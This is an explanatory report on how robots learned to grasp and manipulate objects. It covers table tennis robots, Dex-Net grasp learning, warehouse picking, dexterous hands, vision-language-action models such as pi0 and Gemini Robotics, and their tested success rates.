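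Fixed cameras removed much of the problem of seeing. Ace's arm might block one view of the ball, but rarely all of them. The humanoid robots that played table tennis at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 had even more help. They had no vision of their own and relied on ten motion-capture cameras around the table (Global Times, *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning*, 2026). But they had to keep their balance while swinging a racket. Twelve teams entered, and Peking University's joint team won the final 2–0 (Zhang, *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*, 2026). At the same event, a humanoid rallied with the former tennis champion Zheng Jie, fell on its back chasing a high ball and got up within seconds (Global Times, *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie*, 2026).

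Contact is also much simpler in table tennis than in most handling of objects. The racket touches the ball for about a thousandth of a second, always with the same rubber. A robot turning a cup in its fingers touches it at several points at once, for seconds at a time, and may never have touched that surface before. Even the racket's brief contact was hard to simulate, and D'Ambrosio and colleagues had to give the rubber different properties for topspin and underspin before their simulated bounces matched real ones.

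These wins count against the idea that robots lag simply because the physical world is noisy and fast. With good sensors and a simulator based on good measurements, a learned policy can beat most of the professionals it meets at a sport where a few centimetres decide the point. *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* (Walia, 2026) calls Ace a significant step towards AI that can operate in fast, uncertain settings. Ace's play when the ball hits the net supports this, because quick feedback let it handle a bounce that the simulator could not predict well.

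But Sony spent five years developing Ace to play with one ball, one table and one racket. Repeating that work for every object in a kitchen would be impractical, and the matches did not test whether Ace could handle an object its engineers had not measured. Ace also has no fingers to pick up a ball, and holds it before a serve in a small cup beside the racket.

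## How did robots learn to grasp objects and use their fingers?

Most robots used commercially to pick things up have either a gripper with two parallel jaws or a rubber suction cup. With such a simple hand, the main problem is deciding where to take hold of the object. Robots have become good at this, even with unfamiliar objects. Turning an object within a multi-fingered hand has proved much harder.

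### Computing a grasp from a known shape

For decades, engineers treated grasping as a calculation. A program with the exact shape of an object can try thousands of places for the jaws and keep those where friction will hold, as with the two fingertips on the cup. It can then rank these grasps by the weakest push or twist, from any direction, that would dislodge the object for a given squeeze. Suppose one grip on a mug withstands 5 N from above but only 1 N from the side, while another withstands 2 N from every direction. The second ranks higher because a light sideways nudge could dislodge the mug from the first.

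A robot can store a model of each object it expects to handle, along with the best grasps for it. When it sees an object, it finds the model that fits the camera's depth image, works out how the object is lying and carries out a stored grasp. Mahler, Liang and colleagues tested such a system in *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017). On eight objects for which it had models, the system typically estimated the object's position to within 4.5 mm and its orientation to within 3.5°, and 95% of its grasps succeeded. On ten household objects that were new to it, it used a grasp from the stored model that looked most similar, and only 52% succeeded.

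The calculation was sound, but a robot outside a factory rarely has an accurate model to start from. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Developments and Challenges towards Dexterous and Embodied Robotic Manipulation* that an inaccurate model greatly reduces performance.

### Dex-Net: learning from millions of computed grasps

Mahler and colleagues, at Berkeley, kept the calculation but moved it into the training data, where the shapes are known exactly:

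1. Take 1,500 3D models of objects and choose up to 100 two-jaw grasps on each.
2. Score each grasp many times, with small random errors in the position of the object, the position of the gripper and the friction. The average measures how robust the grasp is.
3. Label the grasp a success if this average passes a threshold and the gripper doesn't hit the object or the table. About 21% of the training examples were successes.
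4. Render a noisy depth picture of the object on a table, and cut out a square of 32 by 32 pixels, centred on the grasp and turned to line up with the jaws.
5. Train a network to predict the label from this square and the gripper's distance from the camera.

This produced 6.7 million examples, and training took about two days on one graphics card. To pick up a real object, which it doesn't need to identify, the robot takes a depth image, finds several hundred pairs of opposite edges, scores each pair with the network, and uses the highest-scoring grasp it can reach.

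| Method | Familiar objects (80 attempts) | New objects (50 attempts) | Planning time, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: grip near the middle | 70% | 60% | 1.8 s |
| Matching to stored models | 95% | 52% | 3.4 s |
| Dex-Net network | 93% | 80% | 0.8 s |

The network in the first column had some extra training on the eight familiar objects. The figures for new objects are based on only 50 attempts, so they are uncertain by 11 to 14 percentage points either way. The lead over matching is clear, but the lead over the rule of thumb is less certain.

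In a further test on 40 household objects, including a can opener and a washcloth, the robot used a slower search that took 2.5 seconds and succeeded on 94 of 100 attempts. The network rated 69 of the chosen grasps as more likely than not to work, and 68 of them did. When the rating is low, a robot can push the object into a better position before trying to lift it.

Dex-Net learned this without any real grasps, while QT-Opt's robots had practised for four months. But Mahler and colleagues gave it an easier task than emptying a bin, because each object lay alone on a table and weighed less than 250 g. Most failures happened when the depth camera missed a thin part of the object, or when the network failed to account for a collision in a narrow space.

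A suction cup needs only one accessible patch of surface, which helps when objects lie in a heap. A cup 3 cm across with half an atmosphere of suction pulls with about 35 N, in theory enough to hold 3.6 kg. But it needs a good seal, so it can't lift a net bag of oranges. In 2019, the Berkeley group published Dex-Net 4.0, which chose between a suction cup and a two-jaw gripper for each pick. It cleared heaps of up to 25 unfamiliar objects with more than 95% reliability, at over 300 picks an hour.

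### Picking in warehouses

Amazon's Robin arms lift packages out of a pile and put them down one at a time for sorting. In 2023, the company's engineers described how Robin chooses a pick. Like Dex-Net, it scores many possible picks by their predicted chance of success, but its predictor learned from about 394,000 real picks in Amazon's buildings. The fleet was handling up to 5 million packages a day and handled more than 200 million during the study period.

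Packages are mostly boxes and padded envelopes with a flat side that a suction cup can grip. The products inside them vary far more, and Amazon stores them tightly packed in fabric compartments. In May 2025, the company introduced Vulcan, a robot that measures force as it pushes items aside to make room for another. Amazon said Vulcan could handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses, at speeds comparable to its employees'. By then, the version that stores items had put away more than 500,000 in a working warehouse. When Vulcan detects that it can't move an item, it alerts a person to take over.

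Relying on people to fix failed grasps is practical only if failures are rare. A robot that makes 600 picks an hour for eight hours makes 4,800 picks, so at 99% reliability it fails 48 times in a shift. If each failure takes a person two minutes to fix, that is 96 minutes of work, so one person can look after five robots. At 99.9%, the robot fails about five times and one person can look after 50. Fifty attempts in a laboratory would be too few to distinguish these two robots, yet the second needs a tenth of the labour. At the 80% that Dex-Net achieved on new objects, there would be 960 failures, and fixing them would take four people.

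These calculations count all failures equally. A gripper that picks up nothing can try again, but a robot that picks up two items at once may send a customer the wrong order without anyone noticing.

### Why fingers are harder than a gripper

A gripper can pick up a key but can't turn it round to fit a lock without putting it down. People can turn it with their fingers, a skill roboticists call *in-hand manipulation*. Some fingers hold the key while others let go and grip it somewhere else.

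The first difficulty is the number of joints. Detailed models of the human hand have 20 to 25 degrees of freedom (Welte and Rayyes, 2025, *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*). The Shadow Dexterous Hand, used in several well-known experiments, has 24, of which it can control 20 independently. If each joint can move forwards, move backwards or stay still, a six-jointed arm with a gripper has 3⁷, or about 2,200, possible actions at each moment. The Shadow Hand's 20 controls have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, not counting the arm, so trial and error takes much longer to find a useful action.

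People don't seem to control every muscle in the hand separately, and a robot can also move its joints in fixed combinations. Welte and Rayyes cite work in which five numbers were enough to describe the movements needed for grasping. Some commercial hands build such combinations into the mechanism. The qb SoftHand2, for example, has 19 joints but only two motors, and its fingers wrap around whatever they touch. Such hands can usually pick up household objects, but turning an object within the hand takes more independent control.

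The other difficulty is that fingers turning a key constantly make and break contact with it, whereas a gripper closes once and keeps the same hold. These abrupt switches make contact hard to predict. The fingers also block the camera's view of the key.

### OpenAI's block and Rubik's Cube

In 2018, OpenAI trained a policy for the Shadow Hand that turned a block on its palm to match a series of requested orientations. The policy learned entirely in simulation, where it gathered about 100 years of practice in 50 hours on more than 6,000 processor cores. On the real hand, it averaged 18.8 orientations in a row before it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached the limit of 50. An orientation counted if it was within about 23° of the request.

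That result depended heavily on the details of the hand. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the same policy a year later, after improving the hand and the simulator, it scored only 4.0. They then compared new policies, testing each one ten times on the real hand.

| Policy | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original hand | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| 2018 policy, modified hand | 33.8 | 4.0 |
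| New policy, simulator varied within hand-chosen ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New policy, ranges widened automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| New policy, ranges widened automatically, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The third and fourth policies did almost equally well in simulation, but one was about five times as good as the other on the real hand. A high score in simulation is therefore poor evidence that a policy will work on a robot. Automatic widening helped because nobody had to guess which settings to vary each time the hardware changed.

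Akkaya and colleagues' main experiment used a Rubik's Cube. Ordinary software calculated the solution, so the hand only had to make two kinds of move: turning the top face by 90° and flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. Both demand precision, since a face that stops too far out of line locks the faces next to it. Training the policy took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice.

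The hand solved the cube in six of ten trials when the scramble took 15 face turns to undo, but in only two of ten when it took 26, the hardest case. The hardest scramble required 43 moves including the flips, so a 20% success rate corresponds to about 96% reliability per move (0.96⁴³ is roughly 0.2).

In those trials, the hand worked without any sense of touch, but it relied on sensors inside the cube to measure the angle of each face and a motion-capture system to track its fingertips. It did worse when the angles were estimated from camera images.

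OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, attributed the decision to faster progress in fields with plenty of data. Other groups found cheaper and more general ways to teach robots the same kind of skill. In 2022, Nvidia trained a hand with 16 joints to turn a block, using 42 years of simulated practice that took 32 hours on a single machine with eight graphics chips. In 2023, a group at MIT published a policy that let a robot hand turn unfamiliar objects with its palm facing down, using one depth camera, typically in about seven seconds. The same year, researchers in San Diego turned objects without any camera, using pads on the fingers and palm that detected only whether something was touching them.

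### T-Rex: a policy that reacts to touch

Each of these policies learned one kind of movement. *T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a single network that could learn many tasks, for a robot with two arms and two hands, each hand with 22 degrees of freedom. The robot's fingertips measure force and how their surface deforms.

Training had three stages. The network first learned from 22,889 hours of first-person video of people using their hands. It then trained on 100 hours of teleoperated robot recordings that included touch, in which operators used 22 basic movements, such as pressing, sliding and wiping, on more than 200 everyday objects. (*T-Rex Dataset*, the project's data page, offers 50 of these hours publicly.) Finally, the network trained on about 100 demonstrations of each task in the test. The varied recordings prepared it better for new tasks than 100 hours of recordings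 that covered only 11 tasks.

Touch is useful only if the robot can react quickly, but a large network that processes pictures is slow. T-Rex therefore divides the work between a slow part and a smaller, faster one. It plans 16 small movements at a time, starting from random numbers and refining them in ten steps. The slow part does the first six steps once per plan, using the camera pictures and the written instruction. The fast part does the last four steps using the latest touch readings, and repeats those steps after every four movements. If a card starts to slip, the robot can adjust its fingers without processing the pictures again.

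Niu and colleagues tested 12 tasks on the real robot, with 16 attempts at each. T-Rex averaged 65%, compared with 35% for the next-best system, EgoScale, which also learned from human video but does not use touch. They also tested T-Rex without touch on six of the tasks.

| Task | T-Rex | T-Rex without touch | EgoScale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn one page | 96% | 76% | 68% |
| Put toothpaste on a brush | 66% | 39% | 38% |
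| Separate one cup from a stack | 78% | 58% | 33% |
| Open a padlock with a key | 47% | 23% | 19% |
| Slide one card out of a sleeve | 70% | 34% | 41% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 35% | 20% | 18% |
| Average | 65% | 42% | 36% |

On these six tasks, removing touch lowered T-Rex's average by 23 points, erasing most of its lead over EgoScale. Keeping touch but replacing the fast updates with readings only once per plan lowered the average by just five points, to 60%.

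Niu and colleagues call these figures success rates, but they include credit for partial completion. *T-Rex Tasks* sets out the scoring, which gives 40% of the marks for the light bulb task before the robot starts to screw the bulb in: 10% for picking up the bulb, 20% for passing it to the other hand and 10% for steadying the socket. A robot could therefore average 35% without lighting the bulb. The scores show that touch helped, but they don't measure how often T-Rex finished a task.

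### Two benchmarks from 2026

Two simulated benchmarks count only completed tasks, and success rates on both are low. For *DexVerse*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks for robot hands and tested four learning methods on 19 of them, with 50 demonstrations per task. The two best methods tied at 34%. One of them, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, had first trained on web data and other robots' recordings, while the other had no pretraining. Yao and colleagues suggest that such pretraining helps a robot see but does little to help it control many fingers.

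Success rates on individual tasks varied widely around the average. π0.5 lifted a carton with two hands every time, and all four methods opened a stapler in at least 84% of attempts. None of the four slid out the blade of a utility knife or pushed a T-shaped block into its target position in any attempt.

*Evo-DexBench* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether practice at some tasks helps with a related one. Its 30 tasks fall into six families. In the turning family, for example, a policy received 50 demonstrations each of turning a tap, a mouse wheel, a coffee machine's knob and a tab on a kettle lid, but only eight of turning a dishwasher's knob. The best of six policies, again π0.5, succeeded 24.4% of the time overall. No policy exceeded 15% on the tasks with eight demonstrations.

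Related practice helped a little, raising π0.5's average on those tasks by 4.2 percentage points. With it, eight demonstrations worked as well as between 16 and 32 without it. Jobs with several stages were the hardest. Most policies completed fewer than 4% of jobs such as opening a cabinet, putting a ball on a shelf and closing the door.

Both benchmarks include tasks that are difficult for current methods, and both test policies that learned from a few dozen demonstrations per task, with no trial and error afterwards. A team that worked on a single task for months would probably do much better, as OpenAI did with the block. The low scores apply to a hand that has to learn many tasks from little data, as a household robot would.

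### Brooks's argument about touch

In September 2025, Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory and a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba, published an essay called *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He criticized plans by companies such as Tesla and Figure to train humanoids largely on video of people at work. Brooks argued that the video leaves out what matters most, the forces and slips that people feel. He pointed out that learning had succeeded with speech and pictures after decades of work on how to record them, and that nobody has a comparable way to record touch.

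Brooks cited one of Roland Johansson's demonstrations, in which a person lights a match easily, then fumbles and takes several times as long after an anaesthetic numbs the fingertips. The person can still see and has a lifetime of practice, so the difference must come from touch. T-Rex's 23-point loss without touch is similar evidence from a robot. In Evo-DexBench, Cheng and colleagues tested only one policy both with and without touch, and touch improved its average result in five of the six families.

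Other evidence suggests that hands can do a lot without a sense of touch. OpenAI's robot hand turned its cube without one, and for most of the past 25 years, surgeons using the da Vinci robot have stitched tissue with almost no sense of force, judging the tension by eye. But these surgeons had spent years handling tissue and thread directly, and they may be drawing on that experience, which a robot trained only on video lacks.

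Niu and colleagues' results are more direct evidence against Brooks's view of video. On the six tasks in the table, T-Rex averaged 18% without the human video or the 100 hours of touch recordings, 34% with only the recordings, 45% with only the video, and 65% with both. So the robot learned a good deal about using its fingers from the video, even though video doesn't record forces. However, every version also trained on demonstrations from the robot itself, so none of them learned from video alone, which is the case Brooks has in mind.

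The same experiment bears on his point about data. The touch recordings were less than half a percent as long as the video, yet they added 20 points to the result from video alone. Part of that gain must come from practice with the robot's own arms and hands, not from touch. Still, a robot may not need anything like an ImageNet of touch if it can learn most of a task by watching. It may need better sensors more urgently. Niu and colleagues report that their sensors distort, that calibration varies from one device to another, and that the robot's palms can't detect touch.

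## Can one trained model handle many household and factory tasks?

A household robot can't have a separate program for every drawer, sock and saucepan. Until about 2022, most learned policies could do only a single task or a narrow family of tasks, such as emptying a bin. Several companies now train one large network on many tasks, mostly by imitation learning, and then adapt it to a new task with at most a few hours of demonstrations. The companies report success rates from 40% for folding trousers to 99% for folding cardboard boxes. Outsiders have tested few of these models and have generally found lower success rates.

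### Why plain copying drifts

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University used imitation learning to train a network called ALVINN to steer a van. The human driver stayed in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contained no examples of steering back from the edge. Pomerleau created these examples by shifting the camera images sideways and computing how a driver would correct the error.

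Without such examples, a small mistake can lead to larger ones. Suppose a policy controls an arm 50 times a second, and each step has a 0.1% chance of taking the arm into a situation unlike any in the recordings. If the policy always recovered at once, a ten-second movement of 500 steps would contain an average of 0.5 bad steps. If it never recovered, 39% of movements would go off course, and the average across all movements would be about 107 bad steps. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps.

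The team that trained the four-legged ANYmal avoided this problem by letting the student policy make mistakes and having a simulated teacher supply the right action each time. A person can't easily do this for a real arm, because it's hard to say what every joint should have done at each moment.

### Predicting a second of motion at a time

*Action chunking* reduces the drift by having the network predict a series of actions at once. Tony Zhao and colleagues introduced it in 2023 with a method called ACT, which they tested on a pair of inexpensive robot arms. ACT predicted 100 actions, or two seconds of movement, at a time. A 500-step movement therefore takes five decisions instead of 500, though each decision is harder.

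Chunks also help with pauses. If a person hesitates before closing the gripper, the recording contains several nearly identical pictures paired with doing nothing. A policy that chooses one action at a time may copy the pause and never move again. In Zhao and colleagues' simulated tests, the success rate averaged 1% with single actions and 44% with chunks of 100. After about ten minutes of demonstrations, ACT on real arms succeeded 80–90% of the time at tasks such as slotting a battery into place.

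An arm that carried out a whole chunk would move for two seconds without using new observations (open-loop control). ACT therefore predicted a new chunk at every step and averaged the overlapping predictions. Later systems usually carry out part of a chunk and then predict another.

Averaging causes trouble when demonstrations disagree. Suppose a pawn stands between the gripper and the knight, and half the demonstrations pass 5 cm to its left and half 5 cm to its right. A network that minimises its average squared error will learn to go straight ahead and hit the pawn. *Diffusion policy*, which Cheng Chi and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this with a method from image generators. During training, the software adds random noise to the demonstrated chunks and the network learns to remove it. To act, the robot starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until a plausible chunk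 remains. The starting noise influences whether that chunk takes the gripper to the left or right of the pawn.

Diffusion policy improved success rates by an average of 47% over earlier methods across 12 tasks. A real robot arm using it pushed a T-shaped block into place in 95% of attempts, compared with 20% for the best alternative. But each policy did only one task.

### Adding knowledge from the web

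A policy trained only on robot demonstrations has no information about objects that don't appear in them. In July 2023, Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, which started from a model already trained on web images and text. The team trained it further on web data and the demonstrations from the RT-1 project. The result was a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions.

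RT-2 wrote its actions as text. The team divided the range of each part of a movement into 256 steps, so eight whole numbers could describe the gripper's change of position and rotation, how far it should open, and whether to stop. This let a model that could answer questions about a picture also answer what the robot should do in the pictured scene.

In unfamiliar situations, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1. When somebody asked for the extinct animal, the robot picked up a toy dinosaur, although no demonstration had used those words. But the web data did not teach RT-2 any new movements. It could apply movements it had already learned to new objects, but it couldn't wring out a cloth if nobody had demonstrated anything similar. The largest version was slow, choosing one to three actions a second.

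### Flow matching and one control cycle

Physical Intelligence combined web knowledge with action chunks in π0, which it released in October 2024. In place of text, π0 produces its actions by *flow matching*, a relative of diffusion. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of

‖*v*(τ*A* + (1 − τ)ε, τ, *o*) − (*A* − ε)‖².

*A* is a chunk of actions from a demonstration, and *o* includes the instruction and the robot's observation at the start of the chunk. ε is a chunk of random numbers the same size as *A*, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of *A* and ε goes into the mixture. The network's output is *v*, and the double bars with the 2 stand for the sum of the squared errors. The network learns which direction leads from the noise to a demonstrated action.

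In the pawn example, *A* is either −5 (left) or +5 (right), and ε is a random number that is rarely outside the range −3 to +3. If the mixture is +2 when τ is 0.5, it could be half of +5 plus half of −1, or half of −5 plus half of +9. Since ε is practically never 9, the demonstration was almost certainly +5, and the network learns to output 5 − (−1) = 6. Half of the way remains, so the action ends up at 2 + 0.5 × 6 = +5. If the mixture had been −2, the action would have ended up at −5, which also avoids the pawn.

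For a robot with two six-jointed arms, one control cycle of π0 goes as follows:

1. Three cameras, one facing the table and one on each wrist, take pictures. The computer reads the 12 joint angles and the openings of the two grippers.
2. The network divides each picture into 256 patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers.
3. A language model with about three billion adjustable numbers processes the patches together with an instruction such as "fold the shirt". Steps 2 and 3 take about 46 milliseconds on a graphics card made for video games.
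4. A network a tenth of that size, the *action expert*, starts with 50 rows of 14 random numbers. It refines them by flow matching in ten steps, using the results from the language model. This takes about 27 milliseconds.
5. Each row now gives a target for every joint and gripper. The robot sends a row to its motors every 0.02 seconds, and they turn the joints towards the targets.
6. After 25 rows, or half a second, the cycle starts again with new pictures.

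The robot would need three or four more actions during the 73 milliseconds of computing. In June 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced a method for computing the next chunk of actions while the arm is still moving. The method keeps the actions that the arm will carry out before the computing finishes, and makes the new ones continue smoothly from them.

Later versions have larger networks. π0.7, from April 2026, joins a language model with four billion adjustable numbers to an action expert with 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

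### The Robot Olympics

Companies usually choose the tasks in their own demonstrations. For its test in December 2025, Physical Intelligence instead used a list of household challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed in a blog post. Holson had sorted them into five events, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in each.

| Event | Best result | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body | Gold | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle |
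| Laundry | Silver | Turn a sock inside out |
| Tools | Gold | Use a key |
| Fingertips | Silver | Pick up mock dog mess with a bag, then turn the bag inside out |
| Washing | Gold | Clean a greasy pan with a sponge and water |

The robot missed two golds, for the dress shirt and the orange, which its gripper couldn't manage unaided. It also did several of the easier tasks, including cleaning a window and making a peanut butter sandwich. Physical Intelligence thought the sandwich, a silver task, was harder than the key, because the robot had to scoop and spread with a knife while controlling its force.

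Physical Intelligence *fine-tuned* a model based on π0.6, training it further on demonstrations of the tasks. Most tasks took less than nine hours of data, and the sock took about eight. The fine-tuned model averaged 52% success and 72% progress. A comparison model that had learned from the web but had no pretraining on robot data never completed a task and averaged 9% progress. A few hours of demonstrations were therefore enough only for a model already trained on many other movements.

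Holson's choice of tasks removed one source of bias, but Physical Intelligence still ran and scored the test itself. It also changed some conditions. The robot picked the key up from a table instead of taking it from a person's hand, and in some tasks it stood on a fixed base, though the company did not expect wheels to make those tasks harder. The company said its policies were often inconsistent and that it had not done everything possible to make them reliable.

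### Practice after imitation

Demonstrations don't contain the mistakes that a policy will make, and people controlling a robot tend to move slowly. Reinforcement learning can help with both problems. It works much better after imitation than from scratch, because a robot that already succeeds half the time has both successes and failures to learn from.

Physical Intelligence introduced a method called Recap with its π*0.6 model in November 2025. The robot attempts a task, and a person may take over to correct it. A second network learns from the recordings to estimate how much time the task still needs, counting a failure as a very long time. Suppose it estimates 40 seconds for a half-folded shirt. Two seconds later, the estimate should be 38 seconds if the robot is on pace. If it is 35, the movement in between gained three seconds. If the cloth slips and the estimate rises to 50, the movement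 lost 12 seconds.

The software labels each movement as good or bad on this basis. The policy trains on both good and bad movements, with the label as part of its input, and when the robot is working it always receives the label "good". On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled the jobs the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

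In March 2026, the company followed this with a method for precise movements that needs only a few hours of robot practice. The method made robots up to three times as fast at tasks such as driving screws and inserting cables, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Physical Intelligence News & Updates*.

Recap produced a specialist model for each task, which seemed to undo the advantage of one general model. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a single model trained on recordings of the specialists at work, among other data. The company labelled each attempt for speed and quality, which let the model learn from clumsy attempts without copying their flaws. It matched the specialists' success rates at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, and was sometimes faster.

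### New tasks from instructions or a single example

Even one hour of demonstrations is a lot to ask of someone who has just bought a new appliance. Physical Intelligence tested its π0.7 model on an air fryer without collecting any demonstrations of the task. When told only to load a sweet potato, the robot did part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used these spoken steps to train a planning model that produced the instructions, so the robot could do the task without a coach or any teleoperation.

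A search of π0.7's training data found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some from a public collection. They looked quite different from what the robot had to do, so π0.7 must have combined them with skills from other tasks. A second model also helps by generating a picture of how the scene should look after the next step.

Some movements, such as pressing two Lego bricks together, are easier to show than to describe. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, reports on a model that can attempt a task from one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The user puts the recording into the model's 30-second memory, and the model needs no further training before the robot tries the task. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, including opening jars, working zips and taking money out of a wallet.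 After a very small amount of training on five minutes of demonstrations, the average rose to 83%.

GEN-1.5 adapted the recorded demonstration to different tools. After learning to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, it swept with a banana, and with a dustpan it lifted the block and tipped it in. It also learned from demonstrations recorded in a simulator, although it had never trained on simulated data. But skills learned from one example were more easily disrupted than those learned through training, and the model's memory is too short for a job such as cleaning a kitchen.

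Another company, Skild AI, aims at longer jobs. Its S1 model learns from one video of a person doing a task that may last ten minutes and have dozens of steps. *Skild AI launches S1* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that S1 succeeded 66% of the time on tasks it had not seen before, compared with 9% for a similar model given written instructions. NVIDIA, which supplies Skild's computing technology, confirms that S1 learns from the video without changing its network. On a task of 30 steps, a 66% success rate would require each step to work about 98.6% of the time. Skild has not published a paper, so nobody outside the company can check how it chose or scored the tasks.

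### Trials in factories and a laundry

The highest published success rates come from repetitive jobs. Generalist's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, compares three models on three of them.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 (2025) | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist pretrained GEN-1 only on recordings from devices that people wore while they worked. The model then needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. It folded a box in about 12 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0 took 34 seconds on identical boxes. Generalist changed the data, the training and the software between versions, so the table doesn't show which change mattered most.

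The company also published long runs in which robots handled 86 T-shirts, more than 200 boxes and more than 1,800 blocks without human help. A robot with 99% reliability would get through 200 boxes without a failure about 13% of the time, and would almost never get through 1,800 blocks. The block-packing policy must therefore be far more reliable than 99%, even if Generalist chose its best run. The robot could also correct some of its own mistakes. For example, when it bumped a washer out of position, it put the washer down and picked it up again, or used its other hand. Generalist says that it has not reached 99% reliability on every task it tried, and that some jobs would need higher reliability than that.

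Other companies have put robots on production lines. Figure, a Californian company, reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours. Their forearms broke more often than any other part. Figure's own vision-language-action model, Helix, divides the work between a large network that interprets the scene 7 to 9 times a second and a small one that updates the upper body's movements 200 times a second. In January 2026, the company showed a robot running a later version, Helix 02, unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a four-minute sequence, but the demonstration doesn't show how often the robot would succeed.

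Google DeepMind's robots divide the work similarly. One model plans the job and passes each step to a vision-language-action model, which turns it into movements, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. Running the July 2026 version, a humanoid with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts.

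*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version on November 10 as DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, lists some of the results.

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
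| Take down a hanging mug | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

These are probably among the largest gains. DeepMind reports relative improvements of 30% to 100% across types of task, and a 30% improvement would raise a success rate from 50% to 65%. In July, DeepMind had reported 32% on a dustpan task, so the earlier figure of zero in the table may come from a different robot or a harder version of the task.

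DeepMind then tried the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order needed on the line. It succeeded 96% of the time. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the model needed only a few weeks of extra training and performed only slightly worse on the real line.

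The companies have not disclosed how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line moved, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If the 96% applies to single brackets and the robot placed one every 30 seconds, it would get about 38 wrong in an eight-hour shift. Someone would have to find and correct these errors before they held up the line.

A laundry can tolerate mistakes more easily. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reported that a Weave Robotics robot running π0.6 at Sea Breeze Cleaners worked by itself 92% of the time. The remaining 8% comes to about 38 minutes of human help in an eight-hour shift. In a warehouse, the same model packed 165 items an hour. The partner that packs online orders said on Physical Intelligence's website that its robots had become noticeably faster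 and more reliable with each version from π0 to π0.6.

### New homes, new robots and tests by outsiders

*Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, treats generalisation to new surroundings, new tasks and new robots as three separate problems. Robots have made progress with unfamiliar rooms. Physical Intelligence designed its April 2025 model, π0.5, to clean kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. The company found that performance improved as the number of homes in the training data increased. With about 100 homes, the model did roughly as well in a new home as a model trained in that home.

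Skills also transfer between robot bodies. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that tasks it had taught only to a pair of small arms also worked on a humanoid and on a different pair of arms. π0.7 folded T-shirts with two heavy industrial arms, although nobody had recorded any laundry folding on them. It did as well as operators who averaged 375 hours of practice on other robots but were trying those arms on laundry for the first time. This is a demanding comparison, but it doesn't show how well the arms could fold after practice.

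Independent tests have been less encouraging. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of a version of π0 in their own lab, without training it on their tasks. On average, it got about 42% of the way through each task. It could often work out what to do with unfamiliar objects, but it sometimes froze partway through or failed to lift an object high enough to clear the edge of a container.

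The same year, Stanford researchers organised the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a set of 50 long household tasks in simulated homes. The winning team built its system on π0.5 and scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. π0.5 also failed most of its attempts in DexVerse and Evo-DexBench, the two simulated benchmarks for robot hands.

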